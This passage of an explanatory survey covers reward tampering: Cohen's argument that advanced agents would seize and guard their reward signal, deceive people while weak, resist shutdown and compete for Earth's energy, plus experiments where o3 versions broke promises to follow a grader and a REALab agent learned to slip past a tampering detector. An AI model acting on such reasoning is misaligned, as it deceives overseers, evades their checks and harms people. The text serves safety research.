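Doubling the horizon makes up for only one extra bit in the description of the camera hypothesis. If that hypothesis took 1,000 more bits to describe, no realistic horizon would make the test worthwhile, so the argument depends heavily on the assumption about bias.

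Cohen accepts that the assumption fails for some agents. A program that has seen only chess positions can explain its rewards with a simple model in which the world is a chessboard and winning produces reward. The rival explanation is far more complicated because it includes a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the result. The program would also have trouble testing between the two explanations, since it can only move pieces. But an agent that works in the physical world has to model computers and cameras anyway. The camera hypothesis uses the same model as the box hypothesis and only attaches the reward to a different part of it. Cohen later estimated a 25 percent chance that the assumption fails for at least 35 percent of very advanced agents whose developers make no effort to avoid the argument, and a 3 percent chance that it fails for 90 percent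 of them. He deliberately tilted these estimates toward optimism.

Designers might try to create the bias themselves. One of Cohen's interviewers suggested putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that people would have to send this message somehow, perhaps by pressing a button, and the agent could then conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Demski's negative examples of bridges fail for a similar reason. Cohen allowed that enough such complications might make the camera hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and said he would like someone to investigate. Seven bits of added complexity would be enough for an agent that looks 100 steps ahead, but an exception for one button may add almost none to a model that already contains the button.

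The assumption that the agent can run a test without giving up much reward is easier to defend. Anyone who denies it has to claim that a very capable agent could not find a single such test among all its possible plans, and Cohen thinks the burden of proof lies with them. The agent may not even have to arrange a test. If glare once made the camera misread a 3 as an 8, the reward that followed would already count against the box hypothesis.

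The time an intervention takes matters more to agents with short horizons. Suppose testing and then taking control of the camera took 30 steps that yielded no reward under either hypothesis. The agent with 100 steps would risk losing 18 units of reward to gain 10, so it would need a credence of about 64 percent in the hypothesis that favors intervening. If the delay were 40 steps or more, it would never intervene. An agent with a million steps and a 30-step delay would still need a credence of less than 0.005 percent.

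### From controlling the signal to guarding it

These figures assume that nobody interferes once the paper is up, but designers who noticed it would take it down or switch the agent off. Suppose an agent with 100 steps left is sure of the camera hypothesis, and that openly seizing the camera would yield a reward of 1 per step if it succeeded and nothing if people stopped it. Honest work would yield 60 in total, so seizing the camera has the higher expected reward only if the chance of success is above 60 percent. Cohen agrees that an agent too weak to take control would have no reason to misbehave openly, since anything that looked bad would get it shut off.

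Such an agent would look well-behaved while it was weak. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the mere possibility of tampering later gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and deceive people. If a takeover would bring far more reward than honest work, the agent might pursue reward beforehand only to avoid suspicion.

Cohen's interviewers also asked why the agent would not just change the memory cell that holds its reward, which sounds much easier than seizing power. He answered that this would not be enough by itself, because people could turn off the computer the next day. Whichever part of the reward process the agent takes control of, it has to protect that part for as long as it wants reward.

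In an article for general readers that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter say they think the agent would never finish making its reward safe, because it could always use more energy to reduce some remaining risk to the camera, whether from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. They think it would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and if it won, people would have none left to live on. In the interview, Cohen gives the example of an agent that can raise its probability of receiving maximal reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. If the agent would lose all of that reward in a failure, this improvement is worth 0.9 years of maximal reward. The agent has no competing use for the energy, so it makes the improvement.

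A reader who questioned Cohen online accepted that advanced agents might intervene in their reward but did not see how catastrophe followed without further assumptions. The first four assumptions are indeed far from enough to imply catastrophe. The other two supply what is missing, but they are sweeping claims about power, and the box example provides no evidence for them. For catastrophe to follow, the agent must also expect each new defense to be safer than leaving things alone. Cohen notes that an agent almost certain of maximal reward becomes wary of doing anything unprecedented, such as taking apart its own computer. If its remaining risk is one in a million, it would reject any project more likely than that to ruin everything, which might include large construction projects.

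Cohen objects to guarding a powerful agent with other advanced agents, because guards of the same kind would also seize their reward if they could. The most capable agent could offer to run a program that secured maximal reward for all of them, and the guards would have no reason to refuse. If designers set up two agents so that one gained whatever the other lost, no such deal would be possible. But Cohen expects that standoff to be unstable, since a lasting advantage for either agent would end it.

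### Which designs still face the ambiguity

Current-reward evaluation does not solve this problem, because an agent whose known reward function scores the camera's picture can control the picture without running the test first. Cohen thinks reward-function tampering is not a real problem for agents that plan with a model, because an agent given its reward function does not need to model that function as something its actions could change. He thinks the real problem is what Everitt and colleagues call input tampering.

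An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function, or ignores its off switch, may still try to secure its camera. Cohen argues that such an agent would probably set up something to do this on its behalf, such as a helper program on other computers. The agent can still foresee a power cut or a broken cable, so it would have reason to avoid a plan that fails whenever it loses contact. If someone later pressed the off switch, that might not stop the plan.

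Belief-based rewards avoid the ambiguity only if the designers have already attached the reward to the right part of the agent's model. Cohen dismisses this solution as unworkable in general because he thinks designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand, but Hibbard's agent learns its own model. If designers use labeled examples to connect the reward to a learned model, however, the same ambiguity between "diamond" and "labeled as a diamond" arises during training, much as in Demski's bridge example. Fixing the connection after training does remove the agent's reason to run experiments on it, because no result could change what the agent maximizes. Whether the agent values diamonds or labels depends on the bias of the training process.

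Uninfluenceable learning shifts the problem in a similar way. A direct learning agent will never consider anything like the camera hypothesis if its designers leave out every goal that concerns the feedback device itself. But the designers must then separate that device from the rest of the agent's model, which Everitt and Hutter also found difficult in value reinforcement learning.

Inferring the goal from a person's actions, as in inverse reinforcement learning, does not remove the ambiguity either. Cohen told Hear This Idea that the person's actions reliably do some good in the world and also cause a record of human actions to enter the agent's computer. The agent might conclude that the person was acting to produce the record. It would then try to take over the computer to keep such records coming. Cohen concedes that an agent may find this hypothesis less plausible than the camera hypothesis.

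The argument is weakest against the counterfactual design. Cohen later acknowledged that it does not apply cleanly there, because nobody holds up a piece of paper under the safe policy that defines the agent's goal, so the box and camera hypotheses always make the same predictions about the only evidence that counts. The same is true of a simpler agent that knows it no longer sees its rewards after training. The original argument assumed that a test would be easy to run but did not separately state that a test had to exist.

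An agent that can never learn whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees should maximize an average of the two, weighted by its credence in each. Suppose it gives the box hypothesis 70 percent and the camera hypothesis 30 percent, and can raise the number on the box to 0.9. Showing the camera a piece of paper with a 1 on it raises the agent's expected reward from 0.9 to $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.93$, so it still tampers. But suppose building a fortress around the camera would use resources that people need, lowering the number on the box from 0.9 to 0.8, and would make the camera's reward only 0.001 more secure. The agent would lose 0.07 and gain 0.0003, so it would not build the fortress. The drawback, Cohen notes, is that such an agent can no longer refine its understanding of the goal from what it sees.

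### Agents that violate the assumptions

Cohen and colleagues discuss several other ways around their argument and their worries about each. The simplest is myopia. An agent that cares about only five steps needs a credence of 23 percent before it tests, and it would struggle to seize and defend anything in that time. Cohen cannot easily imagine an agent taking over the world to improve its reward over the next hour. But if a timer marks the end of the hour, the agent could gain by disabling it, so designers must also consider how long that would take. Researchers have tried a related idea in trained systems. David Lindner told the podcast AXRP (2025) that his method gives a model no reward for the early steps of a long tampering plan, because those steps look strange to the people who judge them.

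Confinement can make myopia safer. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* proposed sealing a human operator in a room with the agent's computer, where the operator reads its output and gives it rewards. The agent maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens, and the episode ends early if anything threatens the seal. The agent might flatter or manipulate the operator, but it gains nothing from events outside the room after the operator leaves. It can still learn from every earlier episode, because an agent's planning horizon and its memory are separate design choices. Its usefulness is limited to what the operator can understand and carry out of the room.

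A pessimistic agent violates the assumption about rational testing. It keeps a set of plausible models and judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward. In the earlier example, honest work is worth 60 under both hypotheses, while testing is worth 100 under the camera hypothesis and 59.4 under the box hypothesis. As long as the box hypothesis stays in its set, the agent values the test at 59.4 and does not run it, however likely it thinks the camera hypothesis is. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act in its place. Cohen says it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. How much more it can earn depends on how pessimistic the designers make it.

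Cohen would prefer developers to use imitation learning, in which a system predicts what a person would do and then does it. No person has ever taken over the world, so an accurate imitator would not either. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator.

Quantilization can serve as a compromise between imitation and maximization, in which the system imitates only the best fraction of what a person might do. It can fail when the imitator is unsure what a person would do. Suppose the imitator gives a one-in-a-million probability to an action that no person would take, only because it cannot rule the action out. If that action has a high enough expected reward, a quantilizer that selects the best one-in-a-trillion fraction of behavior can fill the whole fraction with it, and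 so behave like an ordinary maximizer. Cohen suggests building imitators that give probability only to actions they are confident a person would take, and that ask for another demonstration otherwise.

### Whether the agent has to care about the signal

Critics on web forums have objected that an agent can understand where reward comes from without wanting it. One imagined a monk who knows a narcotic would feel better than any meditation but declines it for the reason Hibbard gave about methamphetamine. An agent could likewise form the camera hypothesis, find that it correctly predicts reward, and still value the world. Another critic pointed out that a person learning a video game uses the score to find out what counts as success, but may not want points gained by cheating.

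This objection shows that whether the test with the sheet of paper refutes the box hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis claims. If the hypothesis predicts which number the agent will receive, the test refutes it. But the hypothesis could instead be about what the designers want, with the received number as evidence of that. The test would then not refute it, because the agent knows that it covered the box, which explains the number. The philosopher de Font Reaulx defends a reading of this second kind, on which reward signals give an agent information about value but do not constitute it. Cohen's formal agent, however, maximizes the reward it receives, so the test does refute the box hypothesis for that agent.

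Cohen replies that a capable agent in a new situation must treat some observations as information about its goal, and that it can interfere with whatever produces them. If a personal assistant learns from hearing "perfect, that's great", it can arrange for its microphone to pick up those words. He also sees no real difference between an agent that simply wants to win at chess and one convinced that reward comes only from winning, and he says either would require an enormous bias toward the intended goal. The reply shows that the opportunity to tamper is hard to remove, but not that every agent able to learn from such observations would want to produce them for their own sake. The critics doubt that every such agent would, and they also question whether training by reward creates agents that seek reward at all.

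## Whether trained systems have reward as their goal

AIXI maximizes reward because Hutter wrote the sum of rewards into its formula, and Cohen defined a formal agent in a similar way. Developers who train a neural network by reinforcement learning also write a reward function, but only the training algorithm has to use it. The training procedure doesn't specify what the resulting policy aims at, if it aims at anything.

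### Training objective and learned objective

REINFORCE, one of the simplest training algorithms for neural networks, shows what the reward does. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is a network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. After the network takes action $a$ in state $s$ and a reward $r$ arrives, the algorithm changes the parameters as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

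Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the last term is the direction that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. Suppose a robot's policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and the robot puts trash in the bin with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If $\theta$ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 1, a reward of 1 for binning the trash raises $\theta$ to 0.5 and the probability from 50 to 62 percent. A reward of 0 leaves $\theta$ unchanged. The reward determines how far the parameters move, but the network doesn't have to receive it as an input or contain anything that represents it.

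Evolution strategies, another family of algorithms, test slightly different policies and favor those that collect the most total reward. They select for reward more directly, but a policy can still score well without having reward as its goal.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the standard terms for this gap in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). The base objective is what the training algorithm optimizes. If the trained network itself searches for plans that achieve some objective, that is its mesa-objective. The two can differ because training only checks the network's behavior in the situations that come up during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned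 to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. An agent can do this without planning, so the gap also exists for networks without a mesa-objective.

### Turner's case against reward as the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, argues that trained agents will probably not have reward as their main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. His argument, which he later limited to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, runs roughly as follows:

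1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action.
2. Early in training, those computations concern the task, because the agent is dealing with the task and not thinking about its reward.
3. Training therefore gives the agent goals related to the task before it gives the agent any strong goal related to reward.
4. Once the agent understands where reward comes from, it judges the plan of seizing it by the goals it already has.
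5. Seizing the reward would reinforce the seizing and weaken those goals, so the agent decides against it.

The first step mostly describes the update rule, although Turner later corrected his wording because reward does not reinforce earlier computations in every algorithm. The argument depends mostly on the second step. Turner asks why a robot that bins trash in a blue room would not come to care about the blue walls, since they too accompany every reward. He sees no more reason to expect the robot to think about reward early on than to think about the walls.

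The last two steps apply Omohundro's argument to a learned goal. They imply that the agent would be reluctant to inflate its reward, but it might still interfere with the reward process. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, remarked that such an agent would probably want control of the reward button to stop anyone from using it to change its goals.

Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these theorems require the agent to try everything, including actions that would kill it. If a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, an algorithm that explored this thoroughly would eventually send the agent there. People do not explore like that, and he expects capable agents will not either. He accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he does not think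 that improving real training methods brings the resulting agents closer to AIXI.

The most common objection is that training selects policies with high reward, so it should produce policies that pursue reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for pursuing reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things.

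This distinction is easy to miss in conversation. Turner describes challenging Yoshua Bengio over a talk that Turner took to claim that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers. A reader of Turner's account suggested that the two had misunderstood each other, since training can search for the policy with the most reward even if the policy it finds pursues something else. Turner replied that Bengio had made claims about how trained policies would behave in new situations and had cited Cohen and colleagues in support.

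### The case that training favors reward-seeking

Turner's answer to the selection objection works as long as doing the task properly earns the most reward. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that it often will not, because the people who evaluate a capable model make mistakes. Suppose evaluators misjudge 5 of every 100 tasks, and on those 5 they give full marks only to work that looks right but is wrong. A model that always does the task properly scores 95, while one that works out what the evaluators will reward, and does that, scores 100. Training then favors the second model.

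Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two reasons a model might seek reward during training. It might value reward for its own sake, or it might seek reward to keep training from changing some other goal. Reward is the final goal only in the first case, but both kinds of model can behave identically during training.

A model could also handle each kind of evaluator mistake with a separate habit, without any general concern for reward. *Physics of RL* (2026), a forum post with a mathematical toy model, describes a competition in each training environment between reasoning about how to get reward and relying on local habits that score well there. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common, and both improve with practice.

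A simplified version shows why the number of environments matters. Suppose reasoning about reward starts at odds of one to a million and at first earns 0.02 more reward per round than local habits. If each round multiplies the odds by $e$ raised to the current advantage, a constant advantage would make the odds even after about 690 rounds. But if the local habits improve and halve the gap every 100 rounds, the advantages add up to only about 2.9, and the odds level off at about 18 to a million.

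With five such environments, reasoning about reward can become the more common approach. If everything it gains in one environment carries over to the others, while local habits do not, the advantages add up to about 14.4, which multiplies the odds by 1.8 million. Unlike Turner's blue walls, reward is present in every training environment.

The result depends on reward-focused reasoning having some advantage and carrying over at least as well as the alternatives. One commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that a model may have to learn the local skill anyway, in which case reasoning about reward is extra work. Another kind of reasoning might also carry over better. The post presents the link between diverse training and reward-seeking as a hypothesis and proposes experiments to test it.

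The second step of Turner's argument is weaker for language models, because they learn from huge amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins and so already have the concept of reward when the first reward arrives. Turner acknowledged in his essay that he had not analyzed this case. He later withdrew the timing argument for language models and said he considered reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training will not produce reward optimization spontaneously. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates a related point, that what reinforcement learning teaches a model can depend heavily on which strategies the model tries first.

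Having "reward" as a goal can also mean several things. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, distinguishes between models that want high reward in the current episode, models that want training to reinforce each of their actions, and models that want their developers to deploy them. These goals may lead to the same behavior in training but carry different risks. A model that cares only about reward for its own current actions has less in common with its copies than a model with a long-term plan for the world does, which is one reason Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes such models as safer in many ways than classic schemers.

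The difference also affects which kinds of tampering training can reinforce. Suppose a model edits its log files because it wants the reward number there to be high. If the training algorithm uses a separate copy of the number, the edit does not reinforce the behavior that produced it, as Redwood Research points out in its work on predicting AI motivations. Editing the copy that the algorithm uses to update the model would reinforce that behavior, whatever the model's motive.

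### Measuring reward-seeking in language models

A model that pursues the task and a model that pursues reward behave alike whenever the reward correctly scores the task. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented news articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

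Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and complete a coding task that required it. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training:

| Version of the model | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
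| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Describing two conflicting authorities was necessary because describing only the grader gave ambiguous results. A model that adopts a style of code after learning that the grader likes it may have inferred that users like it too.

Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 coding evaluations and four versions of o3. On average, the models followed the grader's preference more strongly as training went on, while their choices between other conflicting authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. The increase was clear on some evaluations and mixed on others. The researchers also tested two open models that another group had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one measure of coding style,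 this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models care only about their tasks. However, the evidence that reward-seeking rises during training comes from a single run of o3, and most of the tests were short programming exercises. The fine-tuning could also have changed more than the model's beliefs.

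They also fall short of Turner's definition in two ways. First, Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards, whether it values reward for its own sake or for some other purpose. Second, a model that switches to the quotation marks the grader rewards has not interfered with the grader. The closest match is an example the researchers selected from many transcripts and reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study. A user asked for a random odd number, stray text next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

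Asking models about their motives may not settle whether reward is their goal. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a model that responded to nearly any question about reward with long speculation about what its testers wanted it to think. Such reasoning is compatible with almost any motive. Evidence from inside models may help more. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on its model Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that the model used the representation to earn reward, but not that reward was its final goal.

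### When planning is built in but the goal is learned

A trained policy may not plan at all, which makes it hard to say what its goal is. Steve Byrnes had earlier considered agents that are programmed to plan but learn what to plan for. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the agent learns a model of the world and a value function, which estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation. It chooses the plan with the highest predicted value. Unlike the current-reward agents of Everitt and colleagues, it cannot use its reward function to evaluate imagined futures. It learns about the function only from the rewards it receives.

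Byrnes pictures this agent as a planner with desires and a simple mechanism that edits those desires whenever the reward differs from the prediction. Together, they can count as a reward maximizer even though the planner pursues whatever its desires currently favor. The mechanism doesn't understand the world, so it credits whatever the planner is thinking about when an unexpected reward arrives.

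If the planner sometimes represents the reward signal itself, the agent may come to want that signal. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, in which the agent wants more reward, all else being equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. He expects the weak form to be more likely because food, friendship and other things in the agent's model also get credit for the reward. The signal may get less credit if the credit-assignment mechanism mainly credits events slightly before the reward, but it may get more if the mechanism favors simple functions of what the agent senses over abstract concepts.

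The order in which the agent learns things also matters. Suppose candy brings a reward of 1, and updates raise the value of every concept the agent has in mind equally until the values add up to 1. If the agent learns about candy before it learns about the reward signal, it assigns candy a value of 1. When it later discovers that candy triggers the signal, there is no prediction error left, so the signal gets no value. If the agent had both concepts in mind from the first bite, each would get a value of 0.5. A language model that knows about reward before reinforcement learning begins may be closer to the second case.

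This protection lasts only while the agent predicts its rewards correctly. If it happened to find a way to trigger a reward of 10 directly, the prediction error of 9 would give the mechanism another chance to assign value to the signal.

A planner that understands the mechanism can also foresee that its desires will change. Byrnes expects it to sabotage the mechanism by default, much as a TI-considering agent protects its reward function, unless it wants the editing to continue. So an agent with no interest in reward could still interfere with its training. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes later argued that almost every reward function in the literature would eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave.

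### Which learning rules ignore interference

For some simple algorithms, mathematics can settle part of the question without guesses about what the agent is thinking. Langlois and Everitt worked out what policies common learning rules lead to when someone sometimes replaces the agent's chosen action with another. Three of their four algorithms keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, one for each action in each state. After an action leads to reward $R$ and a new state $S'$, they move the action's value toward one of these targets:

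$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:} &\quad R + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S', a)\\
\text{Virtual Sarsa:} &\quad R + \gamma\, Q(S', A'), \quad A' \text{ drawn from the agent's own policy}\\
\text{Empirical Sarsa:} &\quad R + \gamma\, Q(S', A'), \quad A' \text{ the action that actually happens next}
\end{aligned}
$$

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa estimate future reward as if nobody would override the agent's next action. Empirical Sarsa includes the override in its estimate of future reward, but its policy still picks the present action as if that action would go through. Evolution strategies compare the total reward that whole policies receive, so they take every override into account.

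Langlois and Everitt's simulation test, in which a supervisor aborts the real attempt if the agent's policy would exploit a flaw in simulation, shows all three kinds of behavior. The agent first chooses between the real task, which pays 2 for honest work, 3 for an exploit and $-3$ for an abort, and the simulated one, which pays 0 for honest work and 1 for an exploit. To make sure the agent explores, the environment reverses its first choice 10 percent of the time. Ignoring discounting, the learned policies earn these averages:

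| Learning rule | First choice | In simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | real | exploits | tries to exploit | $-2.6$ |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | real | works honestly | exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning estimates the value of the real task at 2.8 and keeps choosing it, although it actually earns $-2.6$. When the supervisor replaces an exploit with an abort, the algorithm attributes the 3-point loss to aborting, so its estimated value for exploiting stays high. Empirical Sarsa learns that the real task goes badly and chooses the simulation instead, where nobody intervenes. Always choosing the real task and working honestly would earn 1.8, but none of the algorithms learned to do this.

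Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa therefore respond to overrides like TI-ignoring agents, and evolution strategies respond like TI-considering ones. Empirical Sarsa falls between them, with an incentive to steer toward situations where nobody will override it but none to make its policy look harmless to a supervisor. Earlier researchers had suspected that an algorithm's response to overrides depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following or about the best possible one. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides.

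The results give part of Turner's conclusion firmer support. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to a policy that would be optimal without overrides, even if that policy earns little reward when overrides occur. The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and a supervisor's interventions can prevent this. The proof also applies to agents that store values in tables, not to large neural networks, and none of the four algorithms is a policy-gradient method.

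The comparison with TI-ignoring agents does not extend to reward tampering, because all four algorithms use whatever reward they receive. If stepping on a switch raised later rewards from 1 to 3, Q-learning would learn to assign a higher value to stepping on it, as a standard agent would. So the same algorithm can ignore a supervisor who overrides its actions and still learn to inflate its reward.

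### What carries over from the formal results

The theorems about incentives apply to a trained system only to the extent that it behaves like the kind of planner they assume. The 2021 causal-diagram analysis by Everitt and colleagues models an agent that learns a fixed task while acting, but does not cover goals that training might create inside the agent. In that analysis, designers choose current-reward evaluation by changing a subscript in the planner's formula, but a trained network has no such subscript.

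A commenter on *Physics of RL* distinguished whether a system plans ahead from whether it treats the reward process as part of the world it can change. The term "reward-seeking" tends to blur these two questions. The commenter's example was an AI that promotes health and gets reward based on its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. If it plans ahead and treats the reward process as changeable, it might seize the reward signal. If it plans ahead but treats the process as fixed, it might force the user to exercise forever and prevent anyone from switching it off. The formal designs cover both agents, provided we know what they plan for.

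The AI might also tamper without planning to. It could interfere with its reward by chance, receive a high reward and become more likely to do it again. Removing every instrumental goal from an agent's diagram does not rule this out, because the behavior comes from reinforcement rather than from calculating its consequences. For this case, Turner advises keeping the reward button out of the agent's reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

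If training produces a planner with a goal of its own, some of the theorems apply with that goal in place of the reward function. A network whose goal was to put trash in bins, and which could predict how further training would change it, could resist correction for the same reason as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. A correct reward function would not prevent this if the network had learned the wrong goal from it.

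Training may also stop before people start to use the system. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) points out that learning and acting then happen at separate times, whereas an agent that keeps learning does both together. After training stops, there may be no reward left to take control of. A system that had learned to seek reward would have to act on its beliefs about a grader that might not exist, and the formal models of online learning do not predict what it would do.

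The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards does not depend on these assumptions about goals. It bounds the worst-case regret of every policy, so it applies equally to a network whose goal is reward, one whose goal is putting trash in bins, and one with no goal.

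## Experiments on reward tampering in trained agents

Researchers have been building environments since 2020 to study how trained agents behave when they can interfere with the process that produces their reward. These experiments can show an agent gaming a test or altering that process. It is harder to show that the agent has reward as its goal, because training can reinforce both behaviors even in an agent without that goal.

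### Rewards stored in movable blocks

Most simulators send reward through a channel that the agent's actions cannot affect, so agents trained in them cannot tamper with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a platform built at DeepMind, removes that channel. In its 3D world, an agent steers an avatar to collect apples and receives feedback through a register, a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks like any other object.

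To send a reward of 1, the system puts the second block one unit from where the first block originally stood, and the agent reads the current distance between them. If the agent has dragged the first block 20 units in the opposite direction, it reads 21, and every later reward is also 20 too high. Moving the second block corrupts only one reading, because the system repositions that block with each new reward.

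Everitt and colleagues would class this as reward-function tampering, in which they include interference with the function's output. Kumar and colleagues argue that corrupting every output of a reward function amounts to rewriting the function if the agent observes the same feedback either way.

The platform measures tampering as the difference between the number sent and the number read, which shows how much the number was corrupted but not whether the agent meant to corrupt it. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep the blocks in place, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

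In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small ones first. A standard reinforcement learning agent ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and moved them. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues report that this agent tampered in 78 percent of episodes and earned an average of 1.0 point by the true reward function, compared with 14.8 for an agent with a secure reward channel.

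The standard agent behaved as a reward maximizer might, as suggested by the causal-diagram analysis. The experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a neural network to alter its reward process when the means to do so are readily available, but it does not show that the network represented or wanted reward.

### Asking about one action while taking another

The theoretical remedy of decoupled feedback lets an agent in one state receive reports about another. Uesato and colleagues turned the idea into a training algorithm that separates actions instead of states. A supervisor rates how desirable an action is, including its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximize its next rating. Each step of the policy-gradient version runs as follows:

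1. In state $s$, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out $a$ and only asks about $k$.
2. The supervisor rates $k$.
3. Action $a$ takes effect and may disturb the register that carries the rating.
4. The agent reads the possibly corrupted rating $\tilde d$ and makes $k$ more or less likely:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

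This is the REINFORCE update with $k$ in place of $a$. A corrupted rating therefore reinforces whatever the agent asked about, not the action that corrupted the rating.

Suppose the supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, tampering adds 10 to the reading, and the agent does each half the time. If the agent always asked about the action it was taking, it would read 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and would learn to tamper. If it instead chooses the action to ask about independently of the action it takes, it tampers on half of the steps whichever action it asks about. This adds an average of 5 to both readings, so the agent reads 6 for working and 5 for tampering, which keeps the true difference of 1.

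Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected update is the same as with uncorrupted ratings if tampering shifts the ratings of all queries by the same amount. They consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own ratings. A message might do this by persuading the supervisor that such messages are good. If tampering in the example added 10 only to ratings of tampering, an agent that tampered with probability $p$ would receive an average rating of $10p$ for tampering and 1 for working. Training would then favor tampering once $p$ exceeded 10 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee might still hold if such actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to later work.

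They counted an episode as tampering if the number sent and the number read ever differed by more than 10:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
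| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The baseline agent in the last row gained nothing from the registers but still disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes. The better decoupled agent disturbed them no more often.

Replacing long-term reward with approval of the next action produced most of the improvement, cutting tampering from 78 percent to 26 or 18 percent. These approval agents tampered when collecting apples brought them close to a register, but did not make detours to reach one. Decoupling then removed much of the remaining tampering.

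The approval ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor was unusually well informed. The supervisor did not deliberately penalize tampering, which makes the test harder in that respect. Most figures average only two training runs, though Uesato and colleagues report little variation except among the standard agents.

The tampering detector was a separate network that penalized tampering when it recognized it and could end the episode. Uesato and colleagues first tested the detector on a standard agent that had not trained against it, and the detector ended 98 percent of episodes. An agent that trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered without being stopped in 46 percent of episodes. Designers who watched only the detector could have concluded that tampering had become much rarer.

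### Rewarding one step at a time

The approval agents had no reason to create opportunities for tampering later, because each update considered only the next rating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied the same principle to language models. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is the method that David Lindner described to AXRP. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose the action at step $i$ to maximize, respectively,

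$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\text{and}\qquad r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is a judge's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The judge has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can then learn long plans, but only plans whose individual steps look sensible to the judge.

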